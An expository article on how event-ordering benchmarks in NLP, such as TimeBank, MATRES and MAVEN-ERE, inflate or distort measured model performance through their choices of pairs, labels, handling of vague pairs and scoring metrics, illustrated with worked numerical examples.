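# How the construction of event-ordering benchmarks inflates measured model performance

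## Event ordering and the choices a benchmark must make

Event ordering is the task of determining from a text how its events relate in time, such as whether one happened before, during, or at the same time as another. In natural language processing, it is usually called temporal relation extraction. Software depends on it to build timelines from news reports or patients' treatment notes, and to answer questions about when something happened. Researchers measure how well a model does the task with a benchmark, which consists of texts, answers that people have worked out beforehand, and a rule for scoring the model's answers against theirs.

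Labeling the order of every pair of events in a text takes a lot of work. Even a one-page news story can contain hundreds of pairs, and careful readers disagree about some of them. Most benchmarks therefore cover only part of the task, so a model's score depends partly on which part the makers chose.

### Five events in a news item

This invented news item has five event mentions, that is, words that refer to something that happens or holds:

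> Dockworkers in Halmouth *struck* for nine days in May. On the fourth day a crane *collapsed* and a fuel tank *exploded*. The company had *cut* wages in April. In June the two sides *signed* a contract.

All five are verbs here, but *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (Mirza, 2016) uses a definition of events that also includes nouns such as "assistance" and adjectives such as "dormant".

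Ordering the events takes three steps. The first is to find the mentions, which benchmark makers usually mark in advance. The second is to pair them (five events give ten pairs). The third is to label each pair with a relation type.

A reader can easily order most of these events. The word "had" and the names of the months show that the wage cut came first, although the text mentions it fourth. The strike came next, the crane fell and the tank exploded during it, and the signing came last. The text doesn't give the order of the collapse and the explosion. Both happened on the fourth day, and a reader may suspect that one caused the other. Such pairs are usually labeled "vague."

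### Thirteen relations or four labels

In *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, Allen (1983) replaced loose descriptions like "while it lasted" with thirteen exact relations. Allen treats the time of an event as an interval with a start and an end, and the relations cover every way two intervals can lie relative to each other. They consist of six relations, the inverse of each, and equality. In the table below, event A runs from A₁ to A₂ and event B from B₁ to B₂. The last column gives the label based only on the two starting points.

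| Relation of A to B | Inverse | Order of the end points | Starting points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | after | A₁ < A₂ < B₁ < B₂ | before |
| meets | met by | A₁ < A₂ = B₁ < B₂ | before |
| overlaps | overlapped by | A₁ < B₁ < A₂ < B₂ | before |
| contains (or includes) | during | A₁ < B₁ < B₂ < A₂ | before |
| starts | started by | A₁ = B₁ < A₂ < B₂ | equal |
| finishes | finished by | B₁ < A₁ < A₂ = B₂ | after |
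| equals | (itself) | A₁ = B₁ < A₂ = B₂ | equal |

With the inverses counted in, five of the thirteen relations turn into before, five into after and three into equal.

*A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (Ning, Wu and Roth, 2018) introduced the MATRES corpus and a widely used scheme that orders events by when they start. For each pair of events, annotators answer whether A could have started before B and whether B could have started before A. The pair is labeled *before* if only the first answer is yes, *after* if only the second is yes, *equal* if both are no, and *vague* if both are yes. The two questions were assigned as separate jobs because people who saw both at once assumed that one answer had to be yes and the other no.

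Two of the ten labels for the news item change under this scheme. The strike contains both the collapse of the crane and the explosion, but because it started earlier than either, both pairs are now labeled "before". The strike and the signing of the contract also have that label, so the label no longer shows whether the strike was still going on when the second event happened.

There was a good reason to drop end points. When Ning and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare starting points, half of them passed the qualifying test, and their answers matched the experts' 67 percent of the time. For end points, 11 percent passed, accuracy fell to 37 percent, and each answer took 52 seconds instead of 33. Ning and colleagues suspect the difficulty comes from durations, which writers often leave unstated and readers have to guess. Leaving out end points therefore makes a benchmark more reliable,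 but it also removes the questions that people found hardest.

### Why annotators label only some of the pairs

A text with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of events, so doubling the events roughly quadruples the pairs. A pilot study in *EventFull* (Eirew, Nachshoni and colleagues, 2024) used six news stories of about 500 words each. Software found about 60 event mentions per story, or 1,770 pairs. Excluding events that were only wished for, intended or conditional left about 35 mentions, or 595 pairs. The annotators then kept the 16 to 18 most important events, an average of 136 pairs, and ordering them still took about 44 minutes per story.

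Transitive inference shortened the annotation. If A came before B and B came before C, then A came before C, so annotators don't need to judge that pair. Allen's system also allows inferences that combine different relations. For example, if A happened during B and B came before C, then A came before C. The annotation software of Eirew and colleagues filled in such pairs automatically, so annotators had to judge only about 59 of the 136 pairs.

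Many combinations of labels yield no new label, however. If A and C both came before B, their own order remains open, and a vague label anywhere in the chain also stops the inference. Suppose annotators label only the six local pairs in the news item, meaning pairs whose mentions are in the same sentence or in adjacent sentences. The four distant pairs, whose mentions lie more than one sentence apart, stay unlabeled, and transitive inference cannot fill in any of them. For instance, the local labels establish that the start of the strike and the wage cut both came before the crane collapsed. They do not establish which of those two came first, though that is probably the order a reader of the story cares about most.

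The same thing happens in real news text. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) took a corpus with labels for every pair of events, deleted all but the labels for nearby pairs, and used transitive inference to restore as many of the others as possible. This recovered some distant pairs, but most of the relations it added were between events that were still close together.

### What the makers have to decide

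Benchmark makers must decide which events count, which pairs of events to label, which labels to offer, how to handle unclear pairs, and how to score answers.

The choice of events removes many of the hard cases. Ning, Wu and Roth discuss a report in which Serbian police tried to restore order and at least 51 people were killed in clashes. An annotator could defend placing the restoring of order before or after the killings, because the attempt came first but order had not returned by then. The paper's scheme avoids the question by putting intentions, opinions and hypotheses on separate time axes and comparing only events on the same axis. It also covers only verbs. Crowd workers placed 28 percent of the events outside the main axis.

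Annotators of TimeBank, an early and influential corpus, could choose which pairs of events to link. *Exploiting Partially Annotated Data for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2018) says that people given that freedom label the relations that stand out and overlook others, and warns that the resulting pairs are not a random sample of all the pairs in a text. In other datasets, annotators see every pair within a two-sentence window, which prevents oversights inside the window but leaves out pairs that are further apart. Eirew and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation needs a dataset with labels for all pairs, or at least for a random selection of them.

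The number of labels ranges from four to fourteen. TimeML, the standard mark-up scheme for events and times, has fourteen, but none corresponds to Allen's "overlaps". In *Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification*, Sousa, Campos and Jorge (2026) describe how later datasets gradually became simpler, by using fewer relation types, by labelling events but not dates and times, or by labelling start points but not end points. They say this happened because a full set of labels is slow to apply, annotators disagree over it, and the rare relations have hardly any examples. They also say that systems trained on the simpler datasets do not generalise to the relations and event types left out.

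Unclear pairs can disappear during annotation or during scoring. Annotators may skip them, and then nobody can later tell them from pairs that nobody examined. If the benchmark's makers instead keep them under the label "vague", there is a record that someone considered them, but researchers who test models may still leave that label out of the score. *WISTERIA* (2026) describes leaving it out as common practice on two of the main benchmarks and does the same.

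### Agreement between annotators

Benchmark makers often judge an annotation scheme by how often two annotators, working separately, give the same answers. Raw agreement makes a scheme with one very common label look better than it is, because two people who pick that label most of the time will often agree by chance. The usual correction is kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators each answer *before* for 80 percent of pairs and *after* for the rest. They would agree on 68 percent by chance, so if they actually agree on 84 percent, kappa is 0.5.

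Agreement between two experts who tried the starting-point scheme was 0.84, compared with 0.56 to 0.64 for an earlier corpus whose annotators compared whole intervals. Agreement was lower for the label "vague" (0.75) than for "before" (0.90). The 0.84 covers only events that both experts had already accepted as comparable, so part of the improvement comes from leaving out doubtful cases.

Annotating causal relations between events involves the same choices, and the wording of the question matters at least as much there. In a preliminary test by Eirew, Nachshoni and colleagues, annotators reached a kappa of only about 0.2 when they judged, pair by pair, whether one event made the other inevitable, but 0.78 when they picked an event's causes from all the events before it.

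### Scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pairs with the right label. Precision and recall measure performance on one label at a time. For the label *before*, precision (*P*) is the share of the model's *before* answers that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of the true *before* pairs that the model found. F1 combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

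Researchers average results across labels into a single test score in one of two ways. Micro-F1 pools all the pairs and counts each equally, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare relation weighs as much as a frequent one. The two scores can differ widely. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, labelled 360 narratives with all thirteen of Allen's relations and found that 60.7 percent of the pairs they scored were labelled *before*. A program that always answers *before* has an accuracy of 0.607 on their data but a macro-F1 of 0.058.

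Ning, Subramanian and Roth (2019), in *An Improved Neural Baseline for Temporal Relation Extraction*, describe three widely used scores for event ordering. The first is accuracy, and the second is an F1 that treats the label "vague" as the absence of a relation, so a model gets no credit for correctly labelling a pair vague but loses precision if it gives a vague pair a definite order. The third, temporal awareness, compares the model's relations with the annotators' after adding those that follow by transitive inference and removing redundant ones. One of their systems scored 71.7 for accuracy, 76.7 for F1 and 66.0 for awareness on the same test set, a difference of more than ten points due only to the choice of score.

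### Inflation and shortcuts

Inflation is the amount by which a benchmark score exceeds what the same model would score on the full task that people take the benchmark to represent. Whether a score is inflated, and by how much, depends on the claim it is used to support. A score on local pairs accurately measures how well a model orders local pairs, and it misleads only when someone reads it as a measure of how well the model orders the events in a document.

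One possible source of inflation is a dataset shortcut, a pattern that lets a model predict the right label without the ability the benchmark was meant to test. News stories and narratives often mention events in the order they happened, so a model can do fairly well by assuming they always do. On the Halmouth item, this assumption gives the right starting-point label for six of the ten pairs.

The program gets three of the six local pairs right and three of the four distant ones. On this passage, a benchmark limited to local pairs would make it look slightly worse than it is. Dropping distant pairs makes a test easier only if the distant pairs are harder, which has to be measured for each benchmark and model.

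## The arithmetic of pair selection, label merging and scoring

### Pair selection

A model's accuracy on a whole document is a weighted average of its accuracy on local and on distant pairs:

*A*(document) = *w* × *A*(local) + (1 − *w*) × *A*(distant)

Here *w* is the share of the document's pairs that are local. If a benchmark contains only local pairs, its inflation is therefore

*A*(local) − *A*(document) = (1 − *w*) × [*A*(local) − *A*(distant)].

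The result is positive if the model does better on local pairs and negative if it does better on distant ones.

A hypothetical text of 15 sentences with two events each has 30 events, which form 435 pairs. A pair is local if its events are in the same sentence or in adjacent sentences. There are 15 pairs within sentences and four between each of the 14 pairs of adjacent sentences, so 71 pairs are local, about 16 percent. A model that is right on 80 percent of local pairs and 50 percent of distant pairs scores 80 percent on a benchmark of local pairs but 54.9 percent on the whole document. If the two rates are swapped, it scores 50 percent on the local benchmark and 75.1 percent on the document. The local benchmark overstates accuracy on the document by about 25 points in the first case and understates it by the same amount in the second.

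Pair selection can also change which model looks better. Suppose another model is right on 70 percent of local pairs and 65 percent of distant pairs. It scores lower than the first model on the local benchmark (70 percent versus 80 percent) but higher on the document (65.8 percent versus 54.9 percent).

A local score is a weaker guide to the document score in longer texts. With two events per sentence, a text of *s* sentences has *s*(2*s* − 1) event pairs, of which 5*s* − 4 are local. The local share is 47 percent for 5 sentences, 16 percent for 15 and 8 percent for 30. For the 15-sentence text, a local score of 80 percent is compatible with any document score from 13 to 97 percent.

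A random sample avoids this problem, which is why Eirew and colleagues accept one as a substitute for complete annotation. If annotators labeled 71 of the 435 pairs, chosen at random, local and distant pairs would appear in roughly their true proportions. The first model's expected score would be 54.9 percent, with a standard error of about five points for a single document. More documents would reduce the standard error but would not remove the bias from selecting only local pairs.

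The same formula applies to any other division of the pairs, such as by whether the events are verbs or nouns, and to documents of different lengths. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of the pairs right in a text with 10 events and 60 percent in a text with 40 events. The average score is 70 percent, but the pooled score is 61 percent, because the longer text has 780 pairs and the shorter one only 45. Real collections can be similarly uneven. In the narratives that Sakhawat and colleagues annotated, 33 of the 360 passages contain 39.5 percent of all pairs.

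### Merging labels

Suppose a researcher merges some labels into one, both in the annotators' answers and in the model's. This can never lower the model's accuracy. The proof is short:

1. Let *g* be the rule that turns each old label into a new one, for example "includes" into "before".
2. If the model and the annotators gave a pair the same old label, *g* turns both into the same new label. Every right answer stays right.
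3. If they gave different old labels, *g* may turn these into the same new label, which makes a wrong answer right. Otherwise the answer stays wrong.
4. The number of right answers therefore stays the same or rises, while the number of pairs does not change.

The gain equals the share of pairs on which the model confused two labels that the researcher then merged. This invented table shows a model's answers for 100 pairs:

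| Annotators' label | Model: before | Model: includes | Model: after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | 33 | 7 | 5 | 45 |
| includes | 18 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| after | 10 | 0 | 15 | 25 |

The model labels 60 of the 100 pairs correctly (the sum of the diagonal). Of its 40 errors, 25 confuse "includes" with "before". A scheme based on starting points merges those two labels, so the same answers count as 85 correct.

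The majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent label, gains even more here. It gets 45 pairs right before the labels are merged and 75 afterwards, so the model's lead over it shrinks from 15 points to 10.

The proof applies only when the same answers are rescored under coarser labels. If researchers retrain the model on the new labels, its answers change and its accuracy could rise or fall. New annotation can also do more than merge labels. Ning and colleagues describe annotators who can't decide whether one event ended before another began, but who agree on which started first. These annotators have to answer "vague" when they compare whole intervals but can answer "before" when they compare only starting points, so a model that had correctly answered "vague" would now be wrong.

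Macro-F1 can move either way under a merger. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, writes the formula in a form that makes this easy to see:

F1(label) = 2 × correct answers with that label / (times the model gave it + times the annotators gave it)

In the table, F1 is 0.62 for "before", 0.49 for "includes" and 0.67 for "after", so macro-F1 is 0.59. When "before" and "includes" are merged, the combined label has an F1 of 0.90 and "after" stays at 0.67, so macro-F1 rises to 0.78.

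In another invented test, annotators label 50 pairs "before", 40 "includes" and 10 "equal". The model labels all the "before" and "includes" pairs correctly but answers "before" for the ten "equal" pairs. Its F1 values for the three labels are 0.91, 1 and 0 respectively, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.64. Merging "before" and "includes" leaves two values, 0.95 and 0, and macro-F1 drops to 0.47. Accuracy is 90 percent in both cases. Macro-F1 falls because the zero for "equal" now makes up half of the average instead of a third.

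The same proof, with a second annotator in place of the model, shows that merging labels cannot lower raw agreement between annotators. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can rise or fall. *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) proves that in almost any agreement table with three or more labels, merging some pair of labels raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. Kappa rises if annotators confuse the two merged labels unusually often, relative to chance.

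Warrens illustrates this with 200 pairs of parents, in which each parent chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.492 with all three descriptions. Merging two of them changed it to 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560, depending on which two were merged. Warrens cautions against choosing mergers on statistical grounds alone, since the resulting scale may be more reliable but no longer make sense as a measure. In event ordering, a higher kappa after a merger therefore doesn't show that annotators have become better at judging time.

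### Unclear pairs

Some researchers who say they leave "vague" out of the score delete the vague pairs from the test, while others keep them but give no credit for answering "vague".

The F1 commonly used for MATRES keeps them. Ning and colleagues set out the formula in the appendix to their paper on a neural baseline. Call "before", "after" and "equal" definite labels. Let *C* be the number of pairs to which the model gives the correct definite label, *M* the number to which it gives any definite label, and *G* the number to which the annotators gave one. Then

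*P* = *C*/*M*, *R* = *C*/*G*, and F1 = 2*C*/(*M* + *G*).

Suppose annotators mark 40 of 100 pairs as vague, and a model that never answers "vague" gets 45 of the other 60 right. If the researchers delete the vague pairs, the model scores 45/60, or 75 percent. If they keep the vague pairs, recall is still 75 percent, but precision is only 45/100, because the model gave all 40 vague pairs a definite order. F1 is then 90/160, or about 56 percent. Plain accuracy over all four labels is 45 percent.

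As an example of the formula, Zhao, Lin and Durrett (2020) report in *Effective Distant Supervision for Temporal Relation Extraction* that always predicting the most frequent label on the MATRES test set gives a precision of 50.7 and a recall of 58.6. This baseline gives every pair a definite label, so precision and recall would be equal if the vague pairs were removed. Precision is lower because those pairs still count against it.

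It is often hard to tell which method a paper used. *WISTERIA* states that "we exclude the Vague label from evaluation", which could describe either one. The two methods' scores differ by 19 points in the invented example. Reported precision and recall can partly help to identify the method. Han, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Structured Neural Network for Event Temporal Relation Extraction*, note that micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 are identical when every pair has a label and every label counts. Opitz's paper includes a proof that accuracy then has the same value. If a paper's micro-averaged precision and recall differ, its scoring must have left out some label.

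Keeping the vague pairs does penalize a model for inventing an order, but the penalty is weak. Suppose a model is considering one more definite answer, which has a probability *q* of being right. On average, that answer adds *q* to *C* and 1 to *M*. It raises the expected F1 if

2(*C* + *q*)/(*M* + *G* + 1) > 2*C*/(*M* + *G*), which simplifies to *q* > F1/2.

A model with an F1 of 80 percent therefore raises its score, on average, by answering "before" whenever that answer has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. This holds even if the pair has a 55 percent chance of being vague, in which case "vague" would be the better answer under plain accuracy. So developers who tune a model for this F1 have a reason to make it guess on unclear pairs.

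### Pairs that follow from other pairs

Accuracy and F1 count every pair, even those whose order follows from other pairs. The temporal awareness score discounts such pairs. *Transformer-Based Temporal Information Extraction and Application* (2025), a review, describes the version used in the TempEval-3 competition. To calculate precision, the scorer removes redundant relations from the model's output and checks the rest against everything that follows from the annotators' relations. To calculate recall, it removes redundant relations from the annotators' set and checks the rest against everything that follows from the model's relations.

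Suppose five events happened in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a model returns A, B, D, C, E. It gets one of the ten pairs wrong, C and D, so its accuracy is 90 percent. Removing redundant relations from its answer leaves four links, A–B, B–D, D–C and C–E, and three of them are right. Three of the four links in the true order also follow from the model's answer. Precision, recall and the awareness score are therefore all 75 percent.

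Suppose the model instead moves A to the end and returns B, C, D, E, A. Four of the ten pairs are now wrong, so accuracy falls to 60 percent. But three of its four links are still right, and three of the four true links still follow from its answer, so awareness is again 75 percent. The awareness score can therefore be lower or higher than accuracy, and here it doesn't distinguish a small slip from a large one.

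*tieval* (2023), which presents a software package for such evaluations, describes temporal awareness as more reliable than the older scores. It also notes that scorers need a way to handle contradictory answers, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. Recent studies generally do not explore that problem, and they often use different scores, which makes systems harder to compare.

### Skewed labels

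Accuracy is also an average of the recall on each label, weighted by how often the label occurs, so a change in the mix of labels can change the score even if the recall on each label stays the same. A model with a recall of 90 percent for "before" and 40 percent for every other label scores 80 percent on a benchmark where "before" makes up 80 percent of the pairs, and 65 percent where it makes up half. Macro-recall, the unweighted average of recall over the labels, is the same on both. For this reason, Opitz suggests considering it alongside accuracy.

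Skew also explains how a majority baseline can have high accuracy and very low macro-F1. Let *p* be the share of the most frequent label and *n* the number of labels. The baseline's accuracy is *p*. For the frequent label, its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For every other label, F1 is zero. So

macro-F1 = 2*p* / [*n*(1 + *p*)].

When *p* = 0.8, accuracy is 80 percent, and macro-F1 is 0.22 with four labels and 0.07 with thirteen. The formula also reproduces the 0.058 that Sakhawat and colleagues report for always answering "before" on their data.

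Opitz shows that guessing without looking at the input has an expected macro-F1 of at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels, however skewed the labels are. Such guessing can score much higher on accuracy when one label is very common, so an accuracy of 82 percent could reflect real skill on one benchmark and almost none on another.

Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because a few rare pairs can change it a lot. Suppose a test has four labels and 100 pairs, only two of which are "equal", and a model never answers "equal". If the model then gets one of those two right, its accuracy rises by 0.01, while its F1 for "equal" rises from 0 to 0.67 and its macro-F1 rises by about 0.17.

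The name "macro-F1" also covers two calculations. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compare the mean of the labels' F1 values, the version used above, with an F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall. The second is never lower, and the difference can reach 0.5. In one of their examples, a model gets 100 items right for each of two labels and makes 10,000 errors, always mistaking the same label for the other. The first calculation gives 0.02 and the second 0.50. Opitz and Burst recommend the first.

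The choice of calculation can change a model's apparent lead over the majority baseline, because the baseline scores the same under both. Readers often cannot tell which calculation researchers used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions and found a formula for the score in only 23.8 percent of them.

The size of these effects in real data depends on how much worse or better models do on distant pairs, which labels they confuse, and how often each label, including "vague", occurs, so it cannot be determined by arithmetic alone.

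## What the event benchmarks contain and leave out

Several event-ordering benchmarks use the same 36 news articles but differ in how much of the text is labeled. The articles come from TimeBank, whose annotators labeled 1,341 pairs in them. Cassidy, McDowell and colleagues labeled 12,715 pairs for TimeBank-Dense (*An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering*, 2014). Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues arranged all the events of each article on a timeline, which gave them a label for every pair, 102,313 in total (*NarrativeTime*, 2024).

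TimeBank labels 1.3 percent of that total and TimeBank-Dense 12.4 percent. An average article has about 2,800 pairs, of which TimeBank labels 37 and TimeBank-Dense 353. These counts include pairs of an event and a time expression, such as "Friday", and pairs of two time expressions. Rogers and colleagues also break their links down by type, with 79,001 between two events. The parts add up to 104,750, which differs from their reported total by about 2 percent, too little to affect the comparison.

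### The main benchmarks side by side

The table below adds five other collections. *TempEval-3* (UzZaman, Llorens and colleagues, 2012) describes the data and rules of a competition. TDDiscourse contains distant pairs from the 36 articles. *TIMELINE* (Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) contains 48 labeled articles about Covid-19 from the London *Times*. *MAVEN-ERE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikipedia articles. MATRES, which compares only starting points, has two rows because its makers enlarged it after publication.

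| Benchmark | Documents | Events admitted | Sentence window | Labels | Links | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank | 183 | 7,935 of all kinds | none, annotators chose the pairs | 14 | 6,418 | κ 0.71 |
| TempEval-3 | 276 | 11,145 of all kinds | same sentence, or main events of consecutive sentences | 13 | 11,098 | – |
| TimeBank-Dense | 36 | 1,729 of all kinds | same or next sentence | 6 | 12,715 | κ 0.56–0.64 |
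| MATRES, 2018 | 36 | about 1,000 verbs | same or next sentence | 4 | about 1,800 | κ 0.84 |
| MATRES, extended | 275 | 6,099 verbs | same or next sentence | 4 | 13,577 | – |
| TDDiscourse | 36 | from TimeBank | includes distant pairs | – | 6,150 by hand | 69% |
| TIMELINE | 48 | verbs and nouns in the main storyline | whole document | 4 | 8,556 | κ 0.87 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 4,480 | 103,193 of 168 types | whole document | 6 | 1,216,217 | κ 0.68 |
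| NarrativeTime | 36 | 1,715 of all kinds | whole document | 7 | 102,313 | α 0.68 |

The α in the last row is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. The counts for MATRES, TDDiscourse and TIMELINE include only links between events, while the other counts also include links involving time expressions.

Published link counts for TimeBank differ somewhat, with Cassidy and colleagues giving 6,418 and Wang and colleagues 6,115. Some papers also list TimeBank's annotator agreement as 0.55, which is an average of precision and recall, not a kappa. Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro describe TDDiscourse as seven times larger than TimeBank-Dense, a figure that apparently includes automatically derived links.

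The number of events marked depends on how a benchmark defines an event as well as on its texts. TimeBank follows TimeML, in which annotators mark every event. Mirza contrasts this with the ACE scheme, in which annotators mark only "interesting" events of certain types. MAVEN-ERE also uses a list of types, so its annotators ordered every event the list covers, which may not be every event in the article.

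### How the early benchmarks chose their pairs

TimeBank's makers asked annotators to label the relations that mattered for understanding the document. Cassidy and colleagues show what this left out, using a sentence in which police confirm on Friday that a body found along a highway belonged to a certain man. The sentence has three events and one time expression, which make six pairs. TimeBank labels three of them, although all six have a clear order, so a missing link doesn't mean that the order was unclear.

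The first TempEval competition, in 2007, tested three kinds of pairs: an event and a time expression in the same sentence, an event and the date of the document, and the main events of two successive sentences. UzZaman and colleagues explain that the organizers considered the whole problem too broad for a first competition and chose tasks that seemed realistic for annotators and developers. The second competition added pairs in which one event is grammatically subordinate to another. According to Cassidy and colleagues, the competitions also excluded event words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and only one task compared events in different sentences.

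TempEval-3 required more of systems, which had to find the events, decide which to link and choose among 13 labels. The rules still allowed event links only within a sentence or between the main events of consecutive sentences. Much of the hand-labeled training data came from TimeBank. Cassidy and colleagues note that the best system handled pairs in only three grammatical constructions. A system could therefore win a competition on temporal relations without attempting most of the pairs in a document.

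### A judgment on every local pair

Cassidy and colleagues wanted to label every pair of events or times but judged that this would take too long, so they covered every pair within a sentence or in adjacent sentences, plus each event paired with the date of the article. Annotators could not skip a pair. The annotation software filled in any labels that followed from earlier answers, and annotators could not override it, so the labels never contradict one another. The resulting dataset has about ten times as many links per article as TimeBank.

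Annotators had to choose a definite label for a pair of events if they were at least 80 percent confident that the writer meant readers to infer that relation. Otherwise they chose "vague". If two annotators disagreed, the pair also became vague. In one article, firefighters ordered an evacuation and said they would monitor the ground. One annotator took the evacuation to fall within the period of monitoring, while the other found the order unclear, so the corpus labels the pair vague.

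In TimeBank-Dense, 46 percent of the links are labeled "vague". Both annotators chose "vague" for only 28 percent of those links. For 55 percent, only one annotator chose it, and for 17 percent the annotators chose conflicting definite labels. So about a third of all the labels in the corpus record a disagreement, although Cassidy and colleagues call the 46 percent figure the first count of how many temporal relations in news are truly vague.

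The share of vague links also depends heavily on the annotation scheme. It is about 15 percent in NarrativeTime, which uses the same articles, and 61 percent in TIMELINE, which uses different ones.

### Why MATRES narrowed the task

Two annotators of TimeBank-Dense gave the same label to about 65 percent of the links. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because a model that reproduced one annotator's answers exactly would score about 65 percent against the other's. In TimeBank, annotators chose which pairs to label, but Rogers and colleagues cite an audit that still found mistakes in 13 percent of the links it examined.

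Noisy labels also hide differences between models. Suppose a test has two labels, a share *e* of the annotators' answers is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the model's. A model with a true accuracy of *a* then has a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 20 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 80 percent, a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent scores 74 percent, and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 62 percent. The gap between the last two shrinks from 20 points to 12. Noise of this kind understates the ability of any model that is right more than half the time. But if a model has learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, those mistakes can raise its score. Either way, adding more pairs doesn't help much if people cannot label them reliably.

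Ning and colleagues designed MATRES to solve this problem. They argued that much of the effort behind TimeBank-Dense went into pairs of events with no well-defined order. Annotators could think about such a pair for a long time, and it would still be labeled "vague" if they disagreed about the order or agreed that it was unclear. The writers of the texts had not meant to convey the order of these events, and TimeBank's annotators had not linked them.

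MATRES therefore labels only pairs of verbs on the same time axis and compares only their starting points. On the 36 articles, TimeBank-Dense has about 3,400 links between verbs, and MATRES keeps about 1,800 of them. The kappa of 0.84 comes from a pilot in which two experts labeled about 400 relations. Crowd workers then labeled the main axis and matched the experts on 88 percent of the test questions. The whole corpus cost about $400.

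Some of the gain came from discarding hard pairs, but some came from asking annotators a simpler question, which recovered information that the earlier scheme had lost. Ning and colleagues compared TimeBank-Dense and MATRES on the 1,783 pairs that both contain. TimeBank-Dense labels 800 of these vague, and MATRES only 312. Of the 800, MATRES gives a definite label to 608, often because its annotators compared only the events' starting points.

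Ning and colleagues describe the relations they omitted as more challenging than those on a single axis and leave them for later research. In one of their examples, a person worked hard to submit a paper and later attended a conference. Readers will assume that the submission came first, but they rely on knowledge of how conferences work, and the text leaves open whether the person submitted the paper at all.

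### How much of a document MATRES covers

Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro found that 1,413 of the 16,568 possible pairs in MATRES, or 8.5 percent, have a definite label. They used the original version, which has 36 articles. Ning and colleagues later extended the corpus to all the TempEval-3 articles, according to the *MATRES* repository.

The total of 16,568 is far below the 79,001 event pairs that Rogers and colleagues found in the same articles, probably because it includes only events that MATRES admits. The main axis has about 800 of the 1,715 events, a little under half. Half as many events form about a quarter as many pairs, so the main axis would have roughly 17,000 pairs, close to the published figure. The 1,413 definite labels make up 1.8 percent of all 79,001 event pairs.

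The 8.5 percent in MATRES should not be compared with 100 percent, because some pairs of events have no clear order. When Alsayyahi and Batista-Navarro labeled every pair of admitted events in TIMELINE, 39.2 percent received a definite label. But in MATRES, nobody judged most of the remaining pairs.

### Agreement in whole-document benchmarks

The table doesn't show low agreement for benchmarks that cover whole documents, which suggests that distant pairs are not the main cause of disagreement. TIMELINE includes nouns and sets no limit on distance, and its kappa is 0.87. NarrativeTime's agreement of 0.68 is slightly higher than that of TimeBank-Dense, although it covers eight times as many pairs in the same articles.

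TIMELINE leaves out intended, negated and hypothetical events, as well as generic statements, and measures agreement only on events that both annotators marked. Part of its high agreement, like that of MATRES, therefore comes from excluding events. This suggests that widening the window often lowers agreement only slightly, while including doubtful events lowers it more.

The evidence for this is limited because the agreement measures are not fully comparable. When annotators place events on a timeline or date them, one decision determines the order of many pairs, so agreement on one event can count dozens of times. The two NarrativeTime annotators also wrote its guidelines.

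Annotators often read the same passage differently. Rogers and colleagues examined the disagreements in six articles and attributed only 8 percent to mistakes. In 30 percent of the disagreements, one annotator saw a sequence of events where the other saw events at roughly the same time. In 20 percent, one saw an action and the other saw the state that resulted from it. For example, in a report that police found a body "wrapped" in plastic, "wrapped" could mean the act of wrapping or the body's condition. Rogers and colleagues conclude that higher agreement may be impossible if annotators have to order everything in a real news article. A benchmark with a kappa near 0.9 therefore probably leaves out some of these ambiguous cases.

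### The distance between linked events

Wang and colleagues measured how many words separate the linked events in several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Under 50 words | 50 to 200 words | Over 200 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBank-Dense | 94.7% | 5.4% | 0% | 22 |
| MATRES | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0% | 26 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 27.6% | 46.9% | 25.5% | 147 |

A score on MATRES does not measure how well a model orders events more than 200 words apart. In MAVEN-ERE, pairs that far apart make up a quarter of the links. Wang and colleagues write that local pairs and a small set of labels lead to "easier data and inflated model performances".

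The counts show which pairs a benchmark leaves untested, but not whether models do worse on those pairs. Two events far apart in a text may be hard to order because the text doesn't connect them, or easy because they happened years apart. MAVEN-ERE and MATRES also differ in their texts, labels and amount of training data, so a lower score on MAVEN-ERE could have several causes.

A larger benchmark does not necessarily test a wider range of abilities. MAVEN-ERE has six labels, but 85.7 percent of its links are "before" and 12.6 percent are "contains", which leaves 1.7 percent for the other four. Of its 1.2 million links, 88.8 percent follow from other links by transitive inference. It tests distance much more thoroughly than MATRES does, but it contains only 380 examples of its rarest relation, in which one event ends when another begins or ends.

 

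### The same pattern in causal benchmarks

Benchmarks for causal relations test whether a model can tell if one event in a text led to another. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) names Causal-TimeBank and EventStoryLine as the two most widely used. Causal-TimeBank adds causal links to the TempEval-3 news articles and focuses on causes that the text states explicitly, with phrases like "resulted in". EventStoryLine covers 258 news documents on 22 topics, including disasters, shootings and trials.

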